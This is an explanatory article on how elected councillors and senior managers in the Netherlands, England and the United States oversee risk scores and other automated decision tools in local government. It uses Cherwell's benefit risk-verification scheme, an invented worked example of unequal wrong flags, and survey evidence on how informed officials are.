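# How Councillors and Senior Managers Oversee Data-Driven and Automated Decisions in Local Government

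## Which systems and which officials are meant?

Local governments use data analysis, risk scores and AI tools to decide whom to check for fraud, whom to help and what to build or repair. Elected politicians and the senior managers who run the organisation oversee that use. Research from the Netherlands suggests that both groups tend to get involved late. Jonk and Iren (2021), in *Governance and Communication of Algorithmic Decision Making*, interviewed twelve officials at eight municipal organisations. They found that leaders usually encountered such tools through initiatives that began lower in the organisation, and that senior managers became involved when a risk materialised and threatened to attract public attention. The sample is small. Jonk and Iren also chose organisations that had already shown an interest in data, so leaders elsewhere in the country may well have been even less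 involved.

### An ordinary case

Cherwell, a district in Oxfordshire, England, handles claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people pay rent, and Council Tax Reduction, a discount on the local property tax. Under the national default, every new claimant must supply full evidence of their circumstances. Since November 2017 Cherwell has used a voluntary alternative, "risk based verification". Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) sets out the procedure. Details of the claimant's household, income and capital go into the benefits software, and a statistical model built on historical data from local authorities returns a score of low, medium or high risk in real time. The score determines how much proof the claimant must supply.

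The Department for Work and Pensions, the national ministry for benefits, expects about 55% of new claims to be rated low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. High-risk claims would face the heaviest checks. The aim is to pay low-risk claimants sooner and focus staff time on claims where fraud and error are more likely. Age is the only characteristic protected by equality law that goes into the score.

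Many people make decisions that shape the scheme. The model's developers chose the past data it is based on and the details it takes into account. The ministry made the scheme voluntary and set the default. At Cherwell District Council, a benefits manager wrote the report proposing the policy for 2025/26, which listed the evidence each risk group must provide. The assistant director of finance, who is legally responsible for the council's finances, submitted the report. The councillor in charge of finance then presented it to the committee of councillors responsible for approving the policy each year. The committee last did so on 18 March 2026, when it passed the *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2026). A member of the benefits team assesses each claim. Cherwell did not formally consult residents when the scheme began, though it did announce the change.

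### Three definitions

*Data-driven decision-making* means using data analysis, from dashboards to predictions, to inform decisions that people make. *Automated decision-making*, or ADM, means using software to make a decision or strongly shape it. Cherwell's scheme involves both. The score determines the level of checking, so that step is ADM. Staff still decide whether to pay the claim, using the evidence that the score led them to collect.

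An *algorithmic system* is the software together with its data, its rules and the working routine around it. In Cherwell, this includes the model, the claims records, the evidence list and the way staff handle a high-risk case. The wide definition follows a common view among researchers, shared by Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, that the technical part always operates inside an organisation and that its effects depend on both the technology and the organisation.

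Other people define these terms differently. Jonk and Iren count some dashboards and other "business intelligence" as ADM, while many officials use the word "algorithm" only for machine learning. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, and its members spent their first months unable to agree on what such a system was. One question was whether an Excel spreadsheet could qualify. As Levy and colleagues point out, the definition determines which systems are regulated. If a city's rules cover only "AI", they don't apply to a spreadsheet that ranks families for a home visit.

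### From dashboards to generative AI

A dashboard displays figures that the viewer has to interpret, such as the number of open benefit claims by neighbourhood. Most leaders see data in this form. In most of the Dutch municipalities that Jonk and Iren studied, the council and management were already better informed because of better reports and dashboards, but the way they made policy had hardly changed.

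A rule-based tool applies instructions written by people, such as giving a certain discount to households with incomes below a certain amount. Staff can trace any result back to the inputs. Even a tool that uses decades-old technology can have large consequences for a household.

A risk score ranks people or cases for attention. To make one, analysts usually start with past cases whose outcome they know, such as claims that turned out to contain an error. A training procedure searches those cases for combinations of details associated with the outcome. The result is a model, in effect a formula that turns the details of a new case into a number. People then have to choose the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk and decide what happens to those in each group, because the data does not determine either choice.

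Local governments can use scores to decide whom to help as well as whom to check. In Santa Clara County, California, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool combines data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become high-cost users of public services within a year. The purpose is to give those people priority for permanent housing.

Generative AI produces new text, images or speech. An official might use it to summarise a meeting or draft a letter. It can also produce fluent but false statements, so somebody has to check the output against what they know. This check is quick for the minutes of a meeting the official attended, but much slower for a summary of a thousand objections to a building plan.

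A tool's importance has little to do with how advanced it is. For example, a fixed rule that can end a payment matters more than a very capable language model used only to edit a newsletter.

### What local governments use in 2026

Most of the AI use that British local authorities publicise is office work. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, a review for the University of Birmingham, examined 101 published case studies from the United Kingdom. Generative AI was the largest category, with 30 cases, mainly transcription, translation, note-taking and drafting. Systems that combine AI with cameras or other sensors, for example to spot potholes and fly-tipping, came next with 15. There were ten text chatbots and seven voice chatbots. The service with the most cases was customer service, with 20, followed by social care and general office use with 17 each and transport with 12.

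Predictive tools are less common. Camden, in London, uses one to identify households at risk of rent arrears, so that staff can step in before anyone becomes homeless. Bristol has a model that identifies young people at risk of ending up outside education, employment and training.

These counts are a good guide to what authorities and their suppliers want to show, but they don't reliably indicate how many residents have a risk score. Fenning gathered material that appeared from 2023 onwards, including press releases and suppliers' accounts of their own products, and removed any case that did not clearly involve AI. The review could easily miss a scheme like Cherwell's, which dates from 2017 and which its managers describe as "software" and a "mathematical model".

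"Transcription" can also include work that informs decisions. In Kingston, adult social care staff use a tool called Magic Notes to draft case notes and assessments. A person still decides what care somebody gets, but bases that decision partly on text written by software.

The use of AI has spread quickly. In surveys by the Local Government Association, which represents local authorities, 15% of respondents were neither using nor exploring AI in early 2024, compared with 5% in early 2025. About half said in both years that they were at an early stage with AI. Only 74 authorities answered the first survey and 104 the second, so part of the change may reflect who replied.

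American cities look similar. In *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, Dedyaev (2026) compared thirty cases across federal, state and municipal government and found that cities mostly used AI for everyday operations and contact with residents, while federal agencies leaned towards surveillance and enforcement. Dedyaev does not claim that the cases are representative. The study sorts systems into those that strengthen control and those that support services, but Cherwell's tool is hard to place because it removes paperwork for low-risk claimants and checks high-risk claimants for fraud.

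### Who holds power

*Council* here means the elected assembly of a municipality, county or city, and *councillors* are its members. In England people also call the whole organisation "the council", but "local authority" is clearer. The *executive* is the group of politicians who run the local government day to day. *Senior managers* are the top appointed officials, such as a chief executive or a director. How these groups divide the work differs a good deal between countries.

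**The Netherlands.** The council sets goals and limits, and the executive, made up of the mayor and aldermen, governs within them and directs the staff. *Goede raad voor een sterke gemeenteraad*, a handbook for new councillors produced by the Nederlandse Vereniging voor Raadsleden (the councillors' association) with the accountancy firm Deloitte, treats setting those goals and limits as control beforehand and checking the executive's work as control afterwards. Councillors do not normally carry out the checks themselves. They appoint an accountant to examine the annual accounts, can draw on a local audit office that studies whether policies work and use money well, and have a right of inquiry. The accountant's opinion covers the money but not whether a policy achieved anything, so a risk score could perform badly for years without this showing in the accounts.

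The executive can stop a project on its own authority. The council has less precise options, such as refusing the money, changing the local rules the project depends on, or withdrawing its confidence from an alderman. A motion asking the executive to stop carries political weight but is not binding.

Under the cabinet model common in England, the full council adopts the budget and the main policy framework, a leader and cabinet take most other decisions, and senior managers run the services. Councillors outside the cabinet sit on scrutiny committees, which can "call in" many cabinet decisions before they take effect and ask the cabinet to reconsider, but cannot overrule it.

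Several authorities adopted the same kind of tool, risk based verification, but gave different people responsibility for decisions about it. In Cherwell an audit committee approves it. At Arun District Council the cabinet approved it for use from January 2020, in a decision open to call-in, and allowed two senior managers to make minor amendments later. At the Borough Council of King's Lynn & West Norfolk, a councillors' panel supported a plan to extend the scoring from new claims to changes in circumstances before the plan went to the cabinet. At Gedling Borough Council a single cabinet member cancelled the scheme in June 2021. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it proposed to withdraw the service that October, so the cabinet member was in effect following a commercial decision.

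**The United States.** Many American cities have a council and a city manager. The council passes local laws, adopts the budget and hires the manager, a professional administrator who appoints department heads and runs the services. The manager is unelected but does much of what an alderman or cabinet member does elsewhere. The manager can stop a project by instructing the department. The council can stop one by withholding funds, rejecting a contract that needs its approval, passing a ban or, at the extreme, dismissing the manager. In New York and many other large cities, a mayor with their own electoral mandate heads the administration instead.

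Formal charts of this kind don't show how managers divide responsibility for software or what part suppliers play. Officials told Jonk and Iren that responsibility for developing and using these tools was generally unclear. They thought the manager of the service concerned should answer for a tool's use, and the manager of business operations for building and maintaining it. All eight Dutch organisations worked with outside parties, which often made the first approach. In some cases a municipality did not know that a product it had bought contained ADM, and so could not set limits on its use.

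### The policy cycle, and two tasks of a council

The *policy cycle* is a standard way of dividing a policy's life into stages: setting the agenda, designing, deciding, carrying out, evaluating, and ending or changing. The benefits tool passes through all of them. It reaches the agenda when officials decide that full checks on everyone take too long. During design, they settle what evidence a high-risk claimant must bring. Arun's cabinet vote is an example of deciding, and the policy is carried out through the daily scoring of claims. Evaluation means comparing the fraud and error that staff find in each risk group. West Norfolk's extension is an example of changing the policy, and Gedling's cancellation is an example of ending it.

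Software has its own life cycle. Levy and colleagues follow it from the formulation of a problem through data, purchase, governance and front-line use to maintenance, evaluation and sometimes dismantling. They warn that the stages are a tool for analysis, and that real projects return to earlier stages and go through others out of order. The software and policy cycles also don't always line up. A department can buy and test a product before any politician has put the underlying policy on the agenda, and a supplier can update a model years after the vote that approved it.

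A council has a different task at each end. *Framework-setting* is fixing the goals and limits within which the executive acts. For a risk score, that could mean settling whether the municipality may score residents at all, which personal details it may use, and how many honest claimants it is willing to burden for each error it finds. *Scrutiny* is checking what the executive and the organisation have done: whether they kept to those limits, and what the tool achieved. The second task leans heavily on the first, because councillors who never fixed an acceptable rate of false alarms have nothing to hold the actual rate against. (English scrutiny committees also look at proposals in advance, as West Norfolk's panel did, so the name of a committee is a poor guide to which task it is performing.)

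Cherwell's committee sets some of the framework every March, when it approves the policy for the coming financial year. Scrutiny is harder to find in the same papers. Managers undertake to monitor each month how many claims fall into each risk group and how much fraud and error staff detect in each. The covering report to the committee in 2025 gave the ministry's expected shares but none of Cherwell's own figures, though councillors may have received those by another route. The authority does not change the policy during the year because that would complicate the audit of its benefit subsidy, so a councillor who spotted a problem in May would have to wait until the following spring for a new policy.

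## Why do algorithms call for political and managerial judgement?

Anyone who builds a risk score has to decide what it is for, which number measures success, which data to use, where to set the cutoff for cases that get attention, and what happens when the score is wrong. Software cannot settle these questions, and most of the possible answers favour some residents over others. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, therefore treat the design of such systems as a form of policymaking. They make a legal argument about American government agencies, based on cases rather than measurements, but most of the reasoning applies just as well to a Dutch municipality or an English district.

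### Five choices

Santa Clara County's triage tool predicts which homeless people will have high costs, but its makers could have given it a different goal, such as finding those in the worst health. Levy and colleagues think targeting cost may be defensible, because high costs often go with high need and any savings can pay for more help. But a young person who costs little now may suffer greatly and cost much more later. Women, immigrants and minorities may also rank low if they cost less for reasons unrelated to need. The exact wording of a goal can also matter. Levy and colleagues describe research on subsidies to protect households from ruin after a sudden loss of income, in which slightly different but plausible versions of the same aim completely reversed the order in which households should get help.

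Designers of an algorithm usually have to replace the goal with something that has been recorded. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wanted to know which children were at risk of abuse or neglect. Nobody has a full record of that, so the county's model used the files to predict whether somebody would report a child again and whether the child would go into foster care. People in the county disproportionately reported Black and biracial families, so the model partly learned which families get reported.

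The data also had gaps. Much of it came from welfare offices, public health insurance, mental health services and the county jail, so it held less information about families that could afford private treatment.

Developers may also assume that everybody behaves alike. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several shops that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because its software treated round dollar amounts and large purchases made minutes apart as signs of fraud. Mulligan and Bamberger attribute these patterns to women without easy transport shopping together, buying meat for weeks at a time and ordering it by the dollar rather than the pound. They consider it a policy decision whether to use one model for everybody or separate models for different communities.

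Somebody then has to decide how to act on the scores. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common rules for doing so. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the highest category before moving to the next, until the money runs out. Under fixed shares, every category gets a set part of the budget.

Suppose 200 households rank as high need and 800 as lower need. With 600 places, strict ranking helps everyone in the high category and half of the rest. If the budget falls to 200 places, all of them go to the high category. Where two ethnic groups are unevenly spread across the categories, this cut widens the relative gap between them, even if staff treat everyone within a category alike. Moon and Guha show mathematically that the gap can grow without limit as resources shrink. Reserving a fixed share of places for each category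 avoids cutting one off entirely, but some high-need households may then go without while lower-need households get help. Even with better predictions, an agency would have to choose between these rules.

### A worked example

How to respond to errors is easiest to see with numbers. The municipality that follows is invented, as are all its figures.

A council has 10,000 benefit recipients, of whom 500 have an error in their payments. Staff have time to check 1,000 cases. If they pick cases at random, they will find about 50 errors, a tenth of the total. If they use a model that ranks recipients by risk, the 1,000 people it flags will include 250 with errors. The other 750 people flagged are receiving the right amount.

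Among the recipients are 2,000 people who were born abroad. Their payments contain errors exactly as often as everyone else's, in 5% of cases.

| | Random checks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 50 | 250 |
| Errors missed | 450 | 250 |
| Correct cases checked | 950 | 750 |
| Correct cases checked, born abroad | 190 of 1,900 (10%) | 300 of 1,900 (15.8%) |
| Correct cases checked, everyone else | 760 of 7,600 (10%) | 450 of 7,600 (5.9%) |

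Accuracy, in the statistician's sense, is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. This model is 90% accurate because it gets 9,000 cases right: the 250 errors it flags and the 8,750 correct payments it leaves alone. A model that flagged nobody would find no errors, but it would be 95% accurate because 95% of payments are correct. A manager therefore learns almost nothing about whether the tool is worth having from hearing that it is 90% accurate.

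With the model, 200 fewer people with correct payments face a needless check, but people born abroad are worse off. Their chance of a needless check rises from 10% to nearly 16%, while for everyone else it falls below 6%. The two groups have the same error rate, so that can't explain the difference. Perhaps staff used to check people born abroad more often, so the old records contain more of their errors and the model learned to flag them more often. Or perhaps the model relies on a detail such as irregular working hours, which is linked to errors in general but is common among people born abroad even when their payments are correct.

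Statisticians can measure the gap and estimate how many errors staff would miss if they closed it, but they can't use statistics to decide how many missed errors would be too many. That is a question about equal treatment, which elected politicians should answer within the limits of the law.

The municipality also has to decide whether to check all 1,000 cases. Suppose the 500 people with the highest scores include 170 of the errors, which leaves only 80 among the next 500. In the first group, staff check about two people with correct payments for every error they find (330 to 170). In the second, they check more than five (420 to 80), well above the average of three for the whole list. Because the later checks find so few errors, the municipality could reasonably decide to stop at 500.

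An "error" in this example could be an overpayment or an underpayment. If the developers trained the model on cases in which the municipality recovered money, it will search for overpayments. To find underpayments, the developers would need other past cases, such as successful complaints. A councillor might want staff to look for both, and accept that they would probably recover less money from the same 1,000 checks.

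The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what the flag leads to, which could be a phone call, a demand for three months of bank statements or a suspended payment. The table would look the same in each case. But 750 needless phone calls are a nuisance, while 750 suspended payments could leave some households unable to pay the rent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which discusses a hypothetical welfare system, argues that fewer wrong flags are not enough for justice. An authority must also limit the damage that errors do to people's livelihoods, and it should not leave applicants with too much of the burden of correcting them. Here, staff could keep paying people while they check the flags.

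The calculation changes again if a flag leads to an offer of help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study tools that search for the people in greatest need, and assume that a wrong flag does no harm. They ask whether an agency should spend its next euro on a better model or on the capacity to see more people, and compare the two with a ratio:

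prediction-access ratio = (gain from screening slightly more people) ÷ (gain from slightly better prediction)

The ratio is the gain from screening more people divided by the gain from better prediction, where the gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. If the ratio is 3, extra screening is the better buy even when it costs twice as much as the improvement in prediction. For a simple statistical model, the ratio is provably at least 1 under a fairly wide range of conditions, for example when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than the target group contains. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. Better prediction mattered most when a model explained almost nothing or almost everything.

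The number of checks in the invented municipality, 1,000, is therefore a budget decision. For a service that offers help, hiring staff may well achieve more than improving the model. This result doesn't carry over directly to fraud checks, because every extra check can burden somebody whose payments are correct.

### What a refusal would cost

A councillor who hears only that the model wrongly flags 750 people might vote against it, even though random checks would burden 950 people with correct payments and find a fifth as many errors. Leaders who don't understand a tool can reject a good one as easily as they can approve a bad one. Rejecting a good tool is the harder mistake to notice, because nobody complains about errors that staff never found.

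The realistic alternative is often to demand full evidence from everyone. In the hypothetical municipality, 9,500 people would then have to prove that their payments were correct. Cherwell's scheme is meant to spare low-risk claimants that paperwork.

A model can also make treatment more equal. Caseworkers who follow their own hunches will treat similar people differently, and few will write down why. A model scores everyone with the same formula. A flaw in that formula affects every case, but an auditor can work out how often the model wrongly flags people in each group. Levy and colleagues add that officials who have to define "risk" precisely enough for a computer may end up with a clearer policy, which residents and their lawyers can challenge.

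Little is known about how large these benefits are in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use.

### The accountability gap

A developer at a software company could easily have made all the choices in the invented municipality. Most of the AI tools that governments adopt come from outside suppliers, according to Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied how American cities buy them. The council may have voted for "fewer payment errors" without anyone voting on the figure of 15.8%.

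The Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur (Council for Public Administration, ROB) is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament. In *Sturen of gestuurd worden* (2021), it describes an *accountability gap* between the political decision to use data and the effects of that use in practice. Part of the gap lies between "law" and "code", where programmers have to turn a political aim into variables and cut-offs. The rest lies between "code" and "impact", where the effects differ from what the programmers intended.

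The ROB names three causes, including a "transparency paradox" in which organisations that use data know more and more about citizens, while citizens know less and less about those organisations. Municipalities can be in the same position as citizens. The ROB gives the example of a company that sells a municipality smart lampposts, keeps control of the data and charges the municipality to see it.

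Another reason is that dilemmas and value judgements are hidden inside a "black box" analysis. Only the people directly involved know which data and weights it contains, and outsiders tend to assume the result is neutral because it is a number.

The ROB's remaining cause is "digital derailment". Organisations use data for purposes other than the original one, automate the step from analysis to decision, and rarely review what they have done. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used roadside cameras installed for another purpose to catch drivers who had not paid their car tax. Under these conditions a well-meant measure can go wrong, and the correction is often too weak or too late.

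The ROB based its advice on literature and conversations with experts, and did not try to measure the gap. Its two main examples, the childcare benefits scandal and the fraud detection system SyRI, are both national. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that a Dutch court found SyRI's legal basis unlawful in 2020. The size of the gap in an ordinary municipality is therefore uncertain, but it is easy to believe that the gap exists there, since some of Jonk and Iren's municipalities had bought ADM without knowing it.

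To close the gap, the ROB gives politicians four roles, along with a list of questions to ask in debate:

- They set an example. Members of the executive account for their own policy and for the organisations under them, and councillors demand that account.
- They are clients, who can hold the companies they hire to account and put public values into the contract.
- They are regulators, who set rules for the market.
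- They represent residents, speak on their behalf and help them to stand up for themselves.

The ROB wrote this for every tier of government, and some of the roles suit a municipality better than others. A council has little power to regulate the technology market, and the ROB notes that councils cannot oblige private technology companies to account for themselves in public. The role of client looks more promising, because a municipality buying a risk score can refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to report wrong flags by group.

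The ROB also wants politicians to consider which errors are tolerable when an authority profiles individuals, and to set a margin. In the invented municipality, the council could cap the rate of wrong flags in one group at one and a half times the rate in another. The model's rates differ by a factor of 2.7, so it would fail.

### Is this a job for specialists?

Some officials and councillors would object that politicians should set the goal and leave implementation, including the choice of thresholds and training data, to specialists.

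Mulligan and Bamberger explain why agencies often think this way. A new system looks like a new tool for an old task, so buying it feels like buying any other equipment. Staff may lack the skills to assess the design, and the supplier may keep the code secret. American federal law encourages this thinking by exempting agency management and contracts from the procedures that apply to policy. The federal tax agency has described its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" on which it need not consult the public.

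The objection is partly right. Many systems are internal management, and Levy and colleagues give cybersecurity software as an example. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* notes that Mulligan and Bamberger don't want a policy process for every technology purchase either. Even when a system affects residents directly, much of the work needs expertise that councillors don't have. Only a specialist can establish that the wrong-flag rates are 15.8% and 5.9%, or judge whether the difference could be due to chance. Councillors should also stay away from individual scores, for the same reason that they don't decide individual benefit claims.

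Expertise in statistics doesn't give anyone a mandate to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and specialists may not see that decision as their job. Levy and colleagues warn that when policymakers hand a problem to quantitative experts, the experts may accept its definition without anyone examining it. Something like this seems to have happened in Wisconsin, where courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that offenders would commit new crimes. One defendant's challenge reached the state's highest court, but the judges could not establish how the program took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had deliberated about this question, and conclude that it left the decision to the supplier.

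Levy and colleagues' discussion supports treating a choice as a matter of policy if it affects people's rights, involves an ethical trade-off or allocates something valuable. The council or the executive should therefore decide whether to score residents at all, which differences between groups are tolerable and whether a flag may stop a payment. Senior managers can set the routine within those limits, including how long staff get for each check and who reviews a disputed case. Specialists can decide how to store data and which of two methods to use when both produce practically the same list.

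A choice may look technical until somebody works out its effects. Suppose an analyst in the invented municipality tests an alternative model that finds 240 errors instead of 250, but wrongly flags the same share of correct cases, about 8%, among people born abroad as among everyone else. If the analyst has been told to find as many errors as possible, they will keep the original model and councillors will never hear about the alternative. Many councillors would gladly accept finding ten fewer errors in exchange for equal treatment, but they can only do so if the analyst knows that the choice is theirs and tells them about it.

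## How informed and involved are councillors and senior managers?

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from the Dutch interviews by Jonk and Iren. They chose three small municipalities, two medium-sized ones, two large ones, and an organisation that serves seven municipalities with almost 300,000 residents in total. After reading public documents, they asked the twelve officials how their organisations used ADM, who took part and what residents were told. The interviewees checked their own transcripts. Jonk and Iren then sorted 832 relevant statements by topic, including what the council and senior managers knew and did.

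### Involvement from below

According to the interviewees, the council and senior managers knew about any use of data science in their organisation and took part in general decisions about it, but they hardly ever took the initiative. Senior managers had only occasional contact with the data specialists, usually to discuss what a possible project would need. Middle managers concentrated on their own sector. Leaders had not set out an overall strategy and did not use data science for their own strategic decisions. When they held the organisation to account, they still focused mostly on money.

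The interviewees' claim that leaders knew about any use is hard to reconcile with other things they said. Some thought that departments might be using data science "under the radar", often with an outside company, and some municipalities had bought ADM without realising it. Leaders can't hear about systems that their own specialists haven't noticed, so the interviewees probably meant that leaders knew about the projects the data team knew about.

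There were also few data science projects for councillors and senior managers to be involved in. Only one of the eight organisations said it explicitly used data science. Four had started pilots, mainly to become familiar with the methods, and none had set aside money, staff or computing capacity specifically for such projects. Senior managers who spent little time on the subject may have had more urgent work.

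The municipality with the most experience had used an algorithm against welfare fraud. Staff spent 95% less time on the work and found about as much fraud as before, and 95% of the people concerned no longer had to send in forms and bank statements. But the municipality had said at the outset that it wanted to find more fraud, and journalists, interest groups and politicians started asking questions. Its first answers were defensive because it feared that residents would use the details to game the system, and those answers led to more questions. Staff later thought that they might have avoided the criticism by stating a different goal.

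If the council or an alderman had discussed the algorithm's purpose beforehand, they might have chosen a different goal, such as reducing paperwork for honest claimants. Politicians became involved only after the tool was controversial, which fits Jonk and Iren's general finding that they get involved late. But none of the other organisations had experience explaining data science to the public, so that finding may rest largely on this one case.

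All the interviewees agreed that senior managers and politicians should know more about the possibilities and risks of ADM, so that they could get involved earlier in the policy process. They also thought politicians needed to know enough to explain the use of ADM to residents and to protect the "human dimension".

Agreement among these twelve people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nine of them worked mainly with data, as analysts, data scientists, engineers, advisers or project leaders. Two worked on policy, and only one, an alderman, was a politician. None were councillors or chief executives. The study therefore mainly describes how specialists see their leaders. A data scientist may think the alderman shows no interest, while the alderman may think the data team raises issues only once they have become problems. Both could be right, and interviews with one side can't show how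 much each contributes.

American data supports the idea that the initiative to use AI comes from lower down the organisation. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed about 2,000 state and local government employees. Its senior researcher Gerald Young discussed the results in *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, from the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for the people who run American local governments. About a third of respondents said their employer was telling them to use AI, while more than half said it was their team's own preference. Around 60% had received no training from their employer, and 15% to 20% didn't know whether their organisation had rules on AI.

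In the same survey, 28% of respondents said that people rarely or never reviewed the results AI produced. Young worries that a report could reach a city council without the city manager or department head having checked what the AI contributed. The councillors would then be relying on AI without having decided to, and perhaps without knowing it.

### What elected politicians say about themselves

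*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials, run with CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American officials. Both used random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first survey, in spring 2022, received 524 complete responses. The second, a year later and after the release of ChatGPT, received 504 from a separate sample.

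Two of the questions are relevant here. Officials had to say whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. Across both years, 52% said they would not and 30% said they would. They also had to estimate how likely it was that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. This seemed unlikely to 57% and likely to 30%. (The body of the paper has slightly different figures from its summary: 54% felt inadequately informed, and 34% thought decisions likely.)

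The answers to the second question need careful interpretation. Respondents could choose a probability of 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% or 100%, or say that they didn't know, so anyone who thought the chances were about even had to choose a higher or lower figure. Many of the places were small, and an official in a township of 1,500 people may have been right to expect no decisions about AI. Others may have thought only of ChatGPT or robots, so an official could have voted for a new benefits system that included a risk score and still have told Hatz and colleagues that decisions about AI were unlikely.

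These politicians had opinions about AI even though they felt uninformed. The share who wanted government to regulate it rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and 72% of respondents across both years supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. They were less sure about local effects, and 21% said they didn't know how AI would affect bias and discrimination in their own community. A local politician can support fairness in general without being able to tell whether a particular risk score is fair.

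These figures are from 2022 and 2023. Generative AI has since spread through local government, and many of the officials who thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI have probably had to make some. No later national survey seems to have repeated the two questions, so it is unclear whether American councillors now feel better informed. Hatz and colleagues also used separate samples, so they could not follow individual officials from one year to the next.

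In a later survey, in spring 2024, University of Michigan researchers asked local leaders across the state about automated tools in criminal justice. CLOSUP's *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use* (2025) describes uncertainty about the introduction of AI. According to MITechNews' *U-M Survey* (2025), most officials were unsure how accurate automated assessments of public safety risks were. Sheriffs and police chiefs, who might use such tools, tended to view the assessments more favourably than the local government officials and prosecutors who would have to approve or supervise them. These findings are more relevant to overseeing a risk score than answers to a general question about AI would be, but the survey doesn't show which group was better informed.

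The most recent large survey that included councillors measured enthusiasm rather than knowledge. In September and October 2025, CivicPulse surveyed 1,399 local officials, including members of city councils, county commissions and school boards. *Polarization in America* (2026) reports that 80% saw value in using online calendars to involve residents and 74% in livestreaming meetings, but that officials agreed less about the value of complex tools such as AI. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that published the results, described officials' interest in those tools as significantly lower. Officials could be unenthusiastic because they know little about AI or because they know its weaknesses well.

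### City managers

The best source on senior managers in the United States is ICMA's survey from April and May 2024, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*. It received about 635 responses, 83% of them from a chief administrator or their deputy, according to ICMA. AI was a low priority for their local government according to 48% of respondents, while 19% said it was not a priority and only 5% called it a high priority. These answers describe the respondents' organisations, but they probably also partly reflect the managers' own priorities.

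Although AI was a low priority, about half of the respondents reported at least one current use of it, often in water or energy systems. Yet 69% had taken none of the steps on ICMA's list for managing it, such as adopting a policy, training staff, setting up a committee or giving somebody responsibility. About 9% had a policy or strategy for the whole organisation.

Councils had done even less. Only 0.6% of respondents, or about four local governments out of 619, said that their governing body had adopted a resolution on the use of AI. This understates elected politicians' involvement, since they may have discussed AI when they approved a budget or a contract. But it suggests that most councils had not set general limits on how their organisation could use AI.

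When asked to choose up to three urgent barriers within their local government, 77% of managers chose a lack of awareness or understanding of AI, and only 10% chose a lack of support from elected officials. The 77% figure doesn't show who lacked this understanding, which could be front-line staff, councillors or the managers themselves.

Novak (2026), ICMA's executive director, wrote in *Continuing the AI Conversation* that AI was the top issue in the association's latest member survey. Managers who called AI a low priority in 2024 may well be spending a good deal of time on it now, but Novak's column doesn't establish how much they have learned.

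Jordan (2026), in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, an article for the National League of Cities, reports that 10% have assigned staff to AI and 9% have formal policies. Both numbers match ICMA's 2024 results, so they are probably two years old. Jordan also reports that 96% of mayors are interested in using AI. However, an earlier article, Urgent Communications' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, gives 96% as the share of city staff around the world who expressed interest in generative AI. Among the 80 mayors in that survey, the share was 78%, though being interested in AI doesn't mean they know much about it.

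*What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki's small survey of 52 municipal leaders in New York State, gives some idea of how interested leaders might use AI. Many of the respondents were in rural towns and villages. A third reported that their municipality already used AI tools, according to *New Research*, a summary from the state's association of counties (NYSAC). The leaders were most comfortable with internal uses and with tools that give residents information.

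### Support without much knowledge in England

The English surveys come from the Local Government Association (LGA), which invited heads of IT or the senior officers responsible for AI to answer for their authority. In the LGA's *State of the Sector* (2025), respondents chose the five biggest barriers to using AI from a list. The two most common were lack of money (62%) and lack of staff skills (56%). Only 13% chose lack of support from senior leaders, and 4% chose lack of support from political leaders.

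This suggests that leaders are supportive, but councillors can willingly let the IT department go ahead with a project they know nothing about. A councillor who asked hard questions about wrong flags might even be counted as a barrier in such a survey. The question also asked only for the biggest obstacles, so respondents could easily have named a severe shortage of money and left out a moderate problem with leadership.

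Other answers suggest that authorities had done little to prepare councillors. When the LGA asked how they managed the risks of AI, 41% said they had a specific AI policy and 34% mentioned staff training, but only 13% (about 13 or 14 of the 104 authorities) mentioned training for councillors. 79% said they would find it helpful to be offered training for officers and councillors. Half rated their institutional culture, which includes leadership and openness to change, as very or fairly ready for AI, compared with 29% for their data and 21% for the skills of their workforce.

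The respondents did not always know where AI was being used. Only 27% said suppliers had to declare AI in the goods and services they provided, and 25% didn't know what their authority required. If the head of IT doesn't know whether a new version of the housing software contains a predictive model, the councillor responsible for housing is unlikely to know either.

These results are also older than their date suggests. The Local Government Association (LGA) combined new answers with those from its first survey, *Local Government State of the Sector* (2024). Of the 74 authorities that took part in the first round, 58% updated their answers and another 30 authorities joined, so about 31 of the 104 responses date from early 2024. The figures in a later trade magazine article, The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*, match this combined survey. The LGA does not seem to have published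 a separate AI survey in 2026, so its national figures describe the situation in February 2025 at the latest.

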